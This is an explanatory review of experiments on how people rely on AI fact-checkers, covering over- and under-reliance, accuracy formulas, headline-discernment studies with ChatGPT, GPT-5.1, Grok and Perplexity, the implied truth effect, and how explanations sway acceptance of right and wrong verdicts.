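The explanations clearly helped, but participants would have scored 0.78 instead of 0.74 if they had accepted every verdict. Per 100 claims, they made about 10 mistakes where ChatGPT was right and 14 where it was wrong. Under-reliance could be the bigger problem for a highly accurate fact-checker. If people accepted a better model's correct and wrong verdicts at the same rates, they would make more mistakes by rejecting correct verdicts than by accepting wrong ones once the model's accuracy exceeded about 83%.

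In their comments, participants who rejected a correct explanation most often cited personal knowledge or a guess. One had toured Alcatraz and believed a false claim about a music room there because they thought they remembered it. When participants caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the main clues these participants used.

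People who read explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for passages and 2.7 for both. At those rates, someone could check about 59 claims an hour with explanations and 24 with passages, at almost the same overall accuracy. But the passage readers did much better on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. Adding the explanation to the passages seems to have reduced that advantage, and it saved no time.

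The two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the formula gives this group a lower overall accuracy than the group that saw an ordinary explanation. But each participant saw only four or five wrong verdicts on average, so the figures for those claims are imprecise, and the difference between 0.35 with explanations alone and 0.43 with passages added could easily be due to chance.

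More recent work also finds that people miss most AI errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on more than one type of data, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations still raised appropriate reliance by two to four points overall, but the experiment found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

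Participants in Si and colleagues' study had a lot to gain from the model because they did little better than chance on their own. With the same gains and losses per claim, even a model that was right only 35% of the time would have left their overall accuracy unchanged. A hypothetical expert who is 90% accurate unaided has less to gain. If correct verdicts raise the expert's accuracy to 95% and wrong ones lower it to 60%, the expert gains 5 points when the model is right and loses 30 when it is wrong. The model would then have to be about 86% accurate to avoid making the expert less accurate overall. A tool that is very useful to the public could therefore make a specialist worse at checking claims.

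### When a better model makes users worse

A company might switch to a more accurate fact-checking model and find that its users make more mistakes, as in the following invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| User accuracy when the AI is right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| User accuracy when the AI is wrong | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Assisted accuracy** | **0.84** | **0.80** |

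Per 100 claims, model A makes 20 mistakes and model B makes 14. But users catch 12 of model A's mistakes and only about 3 of model B's. To do as well with model B as they did with model A, users would need to catch about 47% of its mistakes.

This could happen if the developers fixed the obvious errors and left the convincing ones. Suppose users had always caught the six fixed mistakes. They would still catch 6 of the remaining 14, for an assisted accuracy of 0.83, only slightly worse than before. A fall to 0.80 means users also miss about three mistakes they used to catch, perhaps because model B's arguments for its wrong verdicts are more persuasive, or because users have stopped checking a system that is nearly always right. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less accurate automation.

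The upgrade does harm only if users also keep rejecting some of model B's correct verdicts. If they accepted every verdict, they would score 0.86 and the upgrade would help them. The example therefore assumes that users reject some correct verdicts and accept most of the wrong ones, as Si and colleagues' participants did to some extent. It shows that an upgrade can do harm, and a company could test the old and new models with users to find out whether a particular upgrade does.

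*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a user who accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise works out the answer alone, which takes effort. For this user, the AI's accuracy matters only on the answers it is confident about. A developer could therefore improve the combined results of the user and the AI by making the AI more reliable on those answers, even if it became less accurate on the others.

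In one artificial dataset, training a simple model for teamwork lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's score from 0.593 to 0.654. The score rewards correct decisions and penalizes mistakes and effort. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the same training lowered the team's actual score, although on three of them it raised the score predicted from the model's stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues showed that the most accurate model is not always the best one to work with, but they simulated the users, so their results provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

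### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Someone who already thinks a claim is false and then sees the verdict "false" may not have relied on the AI. The accuracy figures *r* and *w* include many such cases. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) separate them out by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. They calculate two measures from the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice.

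*Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the correct answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their correct answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1. The imaginary reader who ignored two correct verdicts and followed one wrong one would score 0 on both, despite judging seven out of ten claims correctly.

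For true-or-false claims, the two measures fit neatly into the formula, as long as people never change an answer that the AI agrees with:

*r* = *r*₀ + (1 − *r*₀) × relative AI reliance

*w* = *w*₀ × relative self-reliance

Si and colleagues did not ask people for an answer before showing them ChatGPT's explanations, but the study's averages allow a rough estimate of how the explanations changed people's answers. People seem to have corrected about 67% of the mistakes they would otherwise have made when ChatGPT was right, and kept about 71% of their correct answers when it was wrong. The explanations therefore did less harm than the accuracy of 0.35 on claims ChatGPT got wrong might suggest. People were wrong on 65% of those claims, but they would have been wrong on 51% of them anyway.

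Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only its predictions had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice. For a second group, the software highlighted the words that had influenced each prediction. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, their relative self-reliance was about the same, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly. But the highlighting helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably better at resisting bad advice, a difference that overall accuracy would hide.

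Asking for a first answer has the drawback of changing the task. People may stick to the answer they gave, or think harder than they would if they saw the verdict immediately. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why their participants followed so little of the good advice. A reader who sees Grok's reply directly under a post may behave quite differently.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that people can rely on an AI equally well and still get very different results. In its example, Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake is 50% accurate. Both can always tell whether an AI is right, but the AI is right only 10% of the time. They have to use their own answers for the other 90% of questions, so Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%. The paper therefore recommends judging the overall performance of the person and the AI together.

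The criticism is weaker for simple true-or-false verdicts, since anyone who knows that "true" is wrong also knows the answer. It matters more for claims that might be half true or unproven. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have reached little agreement on how valid these measures are across fields. The measures are most useful alongside the decision benefit, to explain why a tool helped or didn't.

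### When some mistakes cost more

The formula counts believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth as equally bad. To give them different weights, apply it separately to false claims and true ones. If *p* is the share of claims that are false:

weighted benefit = *p* × (cost of believing a falsehood) × (gain in accuracy on false claims) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of rejecting a truth) × (gain in accuracy on true claims)

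A fact-checker can make people less accurate on either true or false claims. Suppose a tool makes people more suspicious, raising their accuracy on false claims from 60% to 80% but lowering it on true claims from 80% to 70%. Across 50 false claims and 50 true ones, they would correctly reject 10 more false claims and wrongly reject 5 more true ones. The tool helps overall if rejecting a true claim is less than twice as bad as believing a false one.

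If only 10 of the 100 claims are false, people reject 2 more falsehoods and 9 more truths. The tool then does more harm than good unless believing a falsehood is at least 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a truth. An experiment that uses equal numbers of true and false claims, as Si and colleagues' did, can therefore make a tool look helpful even if it would make people too suspicious of an ordinary news feed.

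Checking also takes time, and Bansal and colleagues include this in their model. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses *β* points, and working out the answer oneself costs *λ* points whatever the outcome. If *h* is the person's own accuracy, they should accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right is at least:

*h* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*)

Suppose someone is 90% accurate and loses 0.3 points for checking an answer. If a mistake deducts 1 point, they should accept any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. If a mistake deducts 5 points, the threshold rises to 85%. People can apply this rule only if they have a reasonable idea of how likely each answer is to be right.

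### Results across many experiments

The experiments so far are small and use very different tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

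The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as most fact-checking does. Results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own when the AI was better alone, but the combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better alone.

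Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI were 69% accurate. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In the formula, they have a higher *w* without a much lower *r*.

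The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined mostly predate the widespread use of chatbots. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured how the AI did alone.

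The earlier analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the newer one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Studies that include explanations may differ in other ways too, so the newer result does not show that the explanations caused the improvement. An average can also hide opposite effects. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment with law-school admission questions in which explanations made no detectable difference overall, but improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong.

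The comparison with people alone is more relevant to someone deciding whether to consult an AI fact-checker, and its results are encouraging. This is partly because researchers have often studied AI systems much more accurate than their participants, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out, which leaves the participants plenty of room to improve. The comparison with the better of people or AI alone matters more to a platform that could publish the AI's verdicts without human review. Such a platform might get better results by dividing the claims between people and AI than by having people approve every verdict. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI had divided the work.

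### A case where users caught most errors

People sometimes catch an AI's mistakes even when it is more accurate than they are. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), using debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but it should first check that the suing company's paperwork supports its claim. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case for this check.

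The researchers built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents confirm the date of the last payment. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each part of a requirement and links to the exact quotation or table in the original file. Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. About half used the assistant.

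The students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the unaided students and took 26% less time. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, and the students who used it were more accurate still on six of them. On the date of last payment, for example, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant 87%, and students with the assistant 88%.

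The students' lead over the assistant was small and not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the assistant improved students' decisions than that students and the assistant together outperform the assistant alone. Also, only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. Students rejected 9 of these with the assistant and 8 without it.

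Several things probably made the AI's mistakes easier to catch here than in Si and colleagues' experiment. The students had legal training and were already accurate without the AI. Every answer was somewhere in the case file, which averaged about 55 pages, and the assistant pointed to the relevant lines. The time savings were largest for requirements that meant searching several pages for a specific fact, where checking a quotation is much quicker than finding it. When Si and colleagues' participants saw the passages and explanation together, they had citations too, but they had to check them against ten long paragraphs on unfamiliar subjects.

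## What AI verdicts do to readers' beliefs

Unlike the law students, who had a full case file and training in what to look for, someone scrolling through political news has only a headline, a picture and perhaps an AI's comment underneath. Researchers often judge how such a comment affects readers by measuring *discernment*, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. A person who believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 40 points. Someone who believes every headline scores zero, as does someone who believes none, so a fact-checker cannot raise discernment just by making people more suspicious.

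### An experiment with 40 headlines

Before testing chatbots on PolitiFact claims, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. All the participants had passed an attention check that more than half of recruits failed, so they probably read more carefully than most people on social media.

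Some participants saw only the headlines. Others saw a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline, could press a button to reveal it, or saw fact-checks written by people. The ChatGPT answers dated from January 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. The researchers asked ChatGPT once about each headline, to find out whether it considered the headline likely to be true.

ChatGPT correctly judged 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other 2. It judged only 3 of the 20 true headlines to be true, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. In total, it was right about 21 of the 40.

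ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change discernment. People who always saw them scored 4.5 points lower than people who saw none (95% confidence interval: −10 to +0.9). People who could click a button to see them scored 0.3 points lower. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. The results for sharing were similar, with changes of less than one point from ChatGPT's fact-checks and a gain of 9 points from human ones.

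The effects on some headlines are larger than the average effect. This table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's checks with people who saw none, using the researchers' estimates adjusted for age and education.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's judgement | Number | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 |
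| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 |

The two largest changes both made beliefs less accurate. In the unadjusted results, belief fell by 12.75 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called false and rose by 9.12 points for false headlines it was unsure about, while the other three changes were not significant.

It is unclear why an unsure answer would make a false headline more believable. ChatGPT called more than half of all the headlines false, so people may have taken a milder answer as a good sign. That would have been reasonable, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. But belief in those 13 barely rose, which does not fit this explanation well. The other two headlines are also too few to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of how those answers were worded.

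### Was ChatGPT an accurate fact-checker?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that AI fact-checking is "potentially harmful, despite its accuracy". On this reading, people failed to benefit from a good fact-checker. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but those 18 verdicts did not reduce people's belief in the headlines. Its three correct confirmations of true headlines raised belief by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, while human checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points.

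But the 90% figure is ChatGPT's recall, which leaves out the true headlines. ChatGPT was 84% accurate on the 25 headlines where it gave a definite answer and 52.5% accurate on all 40. On this second reading, the experiment tested a poor fact-checker whose recall made it look good.

The human checks are the best evidence for the second reading. They helped almost entirely by making people believe true headlines, and had little effect on belief in false ones. ChatGPT therefore did well on false headlines, where even correct human checks made little difference, and badly on true ones, where checks could help.

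By a rough calculation, discernment would not have improved even if people had responded to ChatGPT's three correct confirmations as they did to human ones. Those confirmations would have raised average belief in true headlines by about 2.3 points (3/20 × 15.6), but ChatGPT's four false alarms would have lowered it by about 2.6 points (4/20 × 12.75).

The second reading therefore explains most of the gap between ChatGPT and the human checks. It doesn't explain the weak response to ChatGPT's correct answers, but the human checks had other advantages that may. Each opened by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, then commented on the publisher's reputation. ChatGPT was not given the publisher's name.

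The human checks were also always correct, which real fact-checkers cannot guarantee. One of the researchers wrote the checks for the true headlines, and the team tested all the human checks in 2024, a year after the rest of the experiment, when people may have known more about the headlines. The 18-point gain is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of short, clear and correct checks, but a less reliable estimate of the difference between human and AI fact-checkers.

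Forcing ChatGPT to answer only "true" or "false" would not have solved the problem. When the researchers later did this with GPT-3.5, it called 13 of the 20 true headlines false, and its overall accuracy was 63%.

### Why the opt-in results are misleading

Among participants who had a button to open the fact-check, those who opened it believed more of the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Their belief was 29 points higher than that of people who did not open it. This difference alone does not show that reading a correct debunk made people believe the falsehood, because participants chose whether to read it.

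The researchers warn against this conclusion because participants chose which checks to open. Someone might click mainly on headlines they already find plausible, hoping to confirm them. People who click a lot may also be more likely to believe headlines in general, and about half the participants did open nearly all the checks, while the other half opened only a few.

Nearly all of the 29-point difference in belief in false headlines must come from who opened the fact-checks and which ones they opened. People with the button opened about 54% of the checks. If opening a check raised belief in a false headline by 29 points, they would have believed false headlines about 16 points more often than the group that saw no fact-checks. The actual difference between the groups was about half a point.

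In the opt-in results, many people read a correct "false" verdict and still said they believed the headline. A button that people can ignore is unlikely to fix this under-reliance.

### A more accurate chatbot

A more recent experiment used a much better fact-checker. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check recent political headlines with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The chatbot had to begin each answer with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources. Participants rated their trust in each of eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about the headline, and rated it again.

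The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot by changing its instructions and the news sites it could search. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, and in the second, 293 people chose one. The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of the true headlines and 85% to 91% of the false ones, depending on the version and the study.

| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
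|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

In each pair of figures, the first comes from the first study and the second from the second study. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. But wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines about as much as correct verdicts raised it, so people do not seem to have been good at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

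With "Unverifiable" verdicts left out, the rates in the first study suggest that a chatbot would do more good than harm if it were right about at least 51% of true headlines and 37% of false ones. GPT-5.1 was well above both thresholds. The 2023 version of ChatGPT gave a definite answer on only seven true headlines and was right about three of them (43%), so its failure to improve discernment is roughly what we would expect.

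The two experiments differed in more than accuracy. He et al. point out that their headlines were all recent, and that people could question the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot of its answer. Their experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to.

The experiments also found opposite effects when the AI was uncertain. An "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had made people more likely to believe them. The exact wording may explain the difference, so we can't infer from either result how people respond to uncertainty in general.

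### Grok and Perplexity on X

Most people who check posts on X use whichever chatbot is available there. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity from 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

The answer often depended on which chatbot people asked. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so two people who asked about the same post could come away with opposite beliefs.

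The researchers also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok did better when the researchers used it through its developer interface instead of on X. Rand puts the agreement for one such version, Grok-4, at 64%, the same as between fact-checkers. A test of the developer version could therefore make the chatbot on X look better than it was.

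Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test how such answers affect beliefs. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is a much better result than ChatGPT's in 2023. The comparison with professionals is only approximate because the studies of professional fact-checks used different claims and participants.

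Together with the GPT-5.1 experiment, this result is strong evidence that people can learn from AI fact-checks when the checks are good enough. The older experiment is still a useful warning about what happens when a company releases a fact-checker that is poor at recognising true claims.

### How people react to Grok's name

Participants reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks depending on their party, but only when the researchers told them that Grok had written the checks. When they did not know the source, people of both parties responded similarly, so the text of the checks did not cause the difference. Naming Perplexity as the source did not divide participants by party.

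Grok's reputation probably explains the split. Grok belongs to Elon Musk, who also owns X, and is described by He and colleagues as explicitly configured to be "not woke". Rand reports that trust in Grok is highly polarised and that Republicans are 59% more likely to use it, while Democrats are 16% more likely to use Perplexity. People may therefore accept or dismiss Grok's verdicts based on how they feel about Grok, whether or not the verdicts are correct.

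Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Grok's verdicts did not simply favour its Republican users. Users from both parties also asked about those posts more often. A Democrat who ignored Grok because of its reputation would therefore sometimes reject a verdict that a Republican's post was inaccurate.

Political leaning mattered much less in the GPT-5.1 experiment. Both versions of the chatbot changed participants' trust in headlines, whatever their own politics. The main exception was that true headlines far from a participant's own views gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

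Those participants had seen only a list of the news outlets each chatbot used. Such a list hints at an unfamiliar chatbot's politics, but people may have had firm opinions about Grok for years. Participants did care about the hint when they could choose a chatbot, as 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If platforms offer several chatbots, many people will probably get their fact-checks from one they already find agreeable.

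### Labels from AI and from people

People may react to learning that a fact-check came from an AI, even when no brand is named. Liao, Lee and colleagues tested this with 291 American adults in *When an AI Says It Is False* (2026). Participants saw posts labelled false by either an AI or human fact-checkers. The label came with contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording or no explanation.

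Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* explains that two stereotypes about machines cancelled each other out. People thought of AI as objective and precise, which increased their trust, but also as lacking human judgement, which reduced it. The second stereotype was stronger when the fact-check relied on evidence, even though people understood those checks better than checks based on wording. An AI may therefore lose some trust when it relies on evidence, because people think that part of fact-checking requires a human.

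Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that readers preferred fact-checks with human involvement. Their 480 participants read fact-checks attributed to a person, an AI or both working together. They rated the AI checks lower in quality and viewed them more negatively, but rated the joint checks more highly.

These two experiments measured trust and perceived quality, not how labels affect people's judgement of the news. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) measured that effect more directly. Warnings from AI, fact-checkers, the platform and other users all reduced trust in false information, and the AI warnings were slightly more effective overall. People's trust in news organisations affected how well the other warnings worked, but made no significant difference to the AI warnings.

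*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) tested fact-check labels on 1,450 Republicans using a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed statements Donald Trump had actually made, most of them false. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers did, and the fact-checkers' labels had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. Across all types of label, however, engagement with misleading posts fell by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

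People may therefore think less of an AI fact-check and still act on it. A platform that chose its labels by asking users which they preferred could easily choose the less effective ones.

### The implied truth effect

A fact-checker can also change what people believe about posts it never labels. If some false posts have warnings, people may assume that posts without warnings have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, named this effect and showed that it can arise even when people reason rationally.

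Suppose a reader thinks a post has a probability *t* of being true. The reader also believes that fact-checkers look at a share *c* of posts and make a mistake on a share *e* of those they check. They add a warning when they judge a post to be false. If the post has no warning, the reader should now think its probability of being true is:

*t* × (1 − *ce*) ÷ [*t* × (1 − *ce*) + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c* + *ce*)]

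Suppose a post seems 50% likely to be true, and assume for now that checkers never make mistakes. The absence of a warning raises the probability to 67% if they check half of all posts, but only to 51% if they check 5%.

AI could make this effect much stronger because people may assume that software checks everything. A reader who thinks an AI checks every post and is right 90% of the time should consider the same unlabelled post 90% likely to be true. But if the AI actually checks only a few posts, the reader will trust the unlabelled ones far too much.

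Pennycook and colleagues first tested the effect on 5,271 people by putting the "disputed" warning, which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. For false headlines without a warning, perceived accuracy rose to 0.229. The rise was small, but about a fifth of the participants who were asked said that headlines without a warning had been checked and verified.

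In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would share. When no headlines were stamped, they were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a much more obvious red "FALSE" stamp, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp.

The stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall because most false headlines had one. If the two effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase how often people shared them. The real threshold is probably lower, since people should infer less from a missing stamp when they know stamps are rare.

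No one seems to have directly tested the implied truth effect with AI fact-checks yet. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT commented on every headline, and He and colleagues' participants had to ask about every headline. Neither experiment could show how readers judge posts that an AI hasn't checked.

The closest evidence comes from studies of labels that tell people an image is AI-generated. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), which reports an experiment in Germany, found that such labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic and unlabelled images slightly more so, though the second effect was only about a fifth as large. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that the labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary images and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated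 ones. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi, which labelled headlines instead of images, found no such effect on unlabelled headlines.

These labels describe how an image was made, so people may respond differently to a verdict on whether a claim is true. How a fact-check appears probably matters too. Grok replies only when someone asks, and most users presumably know that nobody has asked about most posts. When a news feed labels posts automatically, people have more reason to think that unlabelled posts have passed a check.

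Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. Stamping three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE" kept people from becoming more willing to share unstamped headlines. Human fact-checkers rarely have time to confirm ordinary true stories, but an AI could do it quickly. However, it would need to be good at recognising true claims, which was what ChatGPT did worst in 2023.

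## Why explanations persuade even when the verdict is wrong

A bare "TRUE" or "FALSE" gives readers little basis for judging the verdict, so most AI fact-checkers add an explanation. Explanations make people more likely to accept a verdict, which is useful when the verdict is right. But a language model can write a fluent argument for almost anything, including a wrong verdict it has already reached.

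Explanations help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones only if the explanations for wrong verdicts tend to read differently. Suppose a fact-checker is right about 80 of 100 claims, and readers find its explanations convincing for 95% of the correct verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones. That makes 76 correct verdicts with convincing explanations and 18 wrong ones, so a convincing explanation raises the chance that a verdict is right only from 80% to 81%. If readers found just 30% of the explanations for wrong verdicts convincing, the chance would rise to 93%. An unconvincing explanation would then be a useful warning, because only 22% of the verdicts with one would be right.

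### The cost of checking

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In one of its examples, someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer in seconds. If it answers "Munich", where his family moved a year after his birth, the same sentence exposes the mistake.

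Their other example is an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. The explanation based on a wind turbine's lifetime output had a similar weakness. It was correct, but someone without the source documents would have had to look up the energy figures to know that.

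Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies of AI advice with explanations. In five, the explanations made the answer easy to verify, and people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21, the explanations did not make the answer easy to verify, and people with AI did not outperform both. In the other three, people with AI outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

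Even an obviously bad explanation does not prove the verdict wrong. An AI can be right for the wrong reason, so someone who rejects its answer because of a poor argument may reject a correct one. They still have to work out the right answer themselves, so the explanation has saved them no time.

### Why people skip the check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by getting it right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

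For small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. For the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took so much effort. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

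A rough calculation shows why people might reasonably skip a check. Suppose a fact-checker is right 90% of the time and a reader would catch half of its mistakes by checking. The reader then has to check 20 verdicts, on average, to avoid one mistake. That takes just over three minutes if each check takes ten seconds, but 50 minutes if each takes two and a half minutes. If the fact-checker improves to 98% accuracy, the slower checks take more than four hours per avoided mistake, and few people would spend that long to avoid a mistake about something minor, such as celebrity gossip.

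In one version of the maze task, the AI's route turned blue where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Such a cue would be hard to add to a fact-checker, because software that could locate the mistake in its own argument should not have given the wrong verdict. A wrong fact-check may also contain nothing as obvious as a route through a wall, since every sentence in it can be plausible.

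### Explanations people cannot verify

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately made checking difficult. They showed 125 high school graduates AI answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants lost 25 cents of their bonus for each answer they misjudged.

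One group of 25 saw only the answers from the model DeepSeek R1. A second group also saw its *reasoning trace*, the long working the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to justify the answer. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
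|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The after-the-fact explanations fit this description fairly well, since they raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. But the traces left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, and people who saw them were as accurate overall as people who saw arguments for and against. Even the summaries raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

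The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations with confidence. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be due to chance. The results show more clearly that no explanation helped much, since guessing would have given 50% accuracy and the best groups reached only about 60%.

One published example suggests why hearing both sides did not help more. The AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying an actual one. A list like that could accompany almost any answer, so it may make readers more cautious without showing them where to look for an error.

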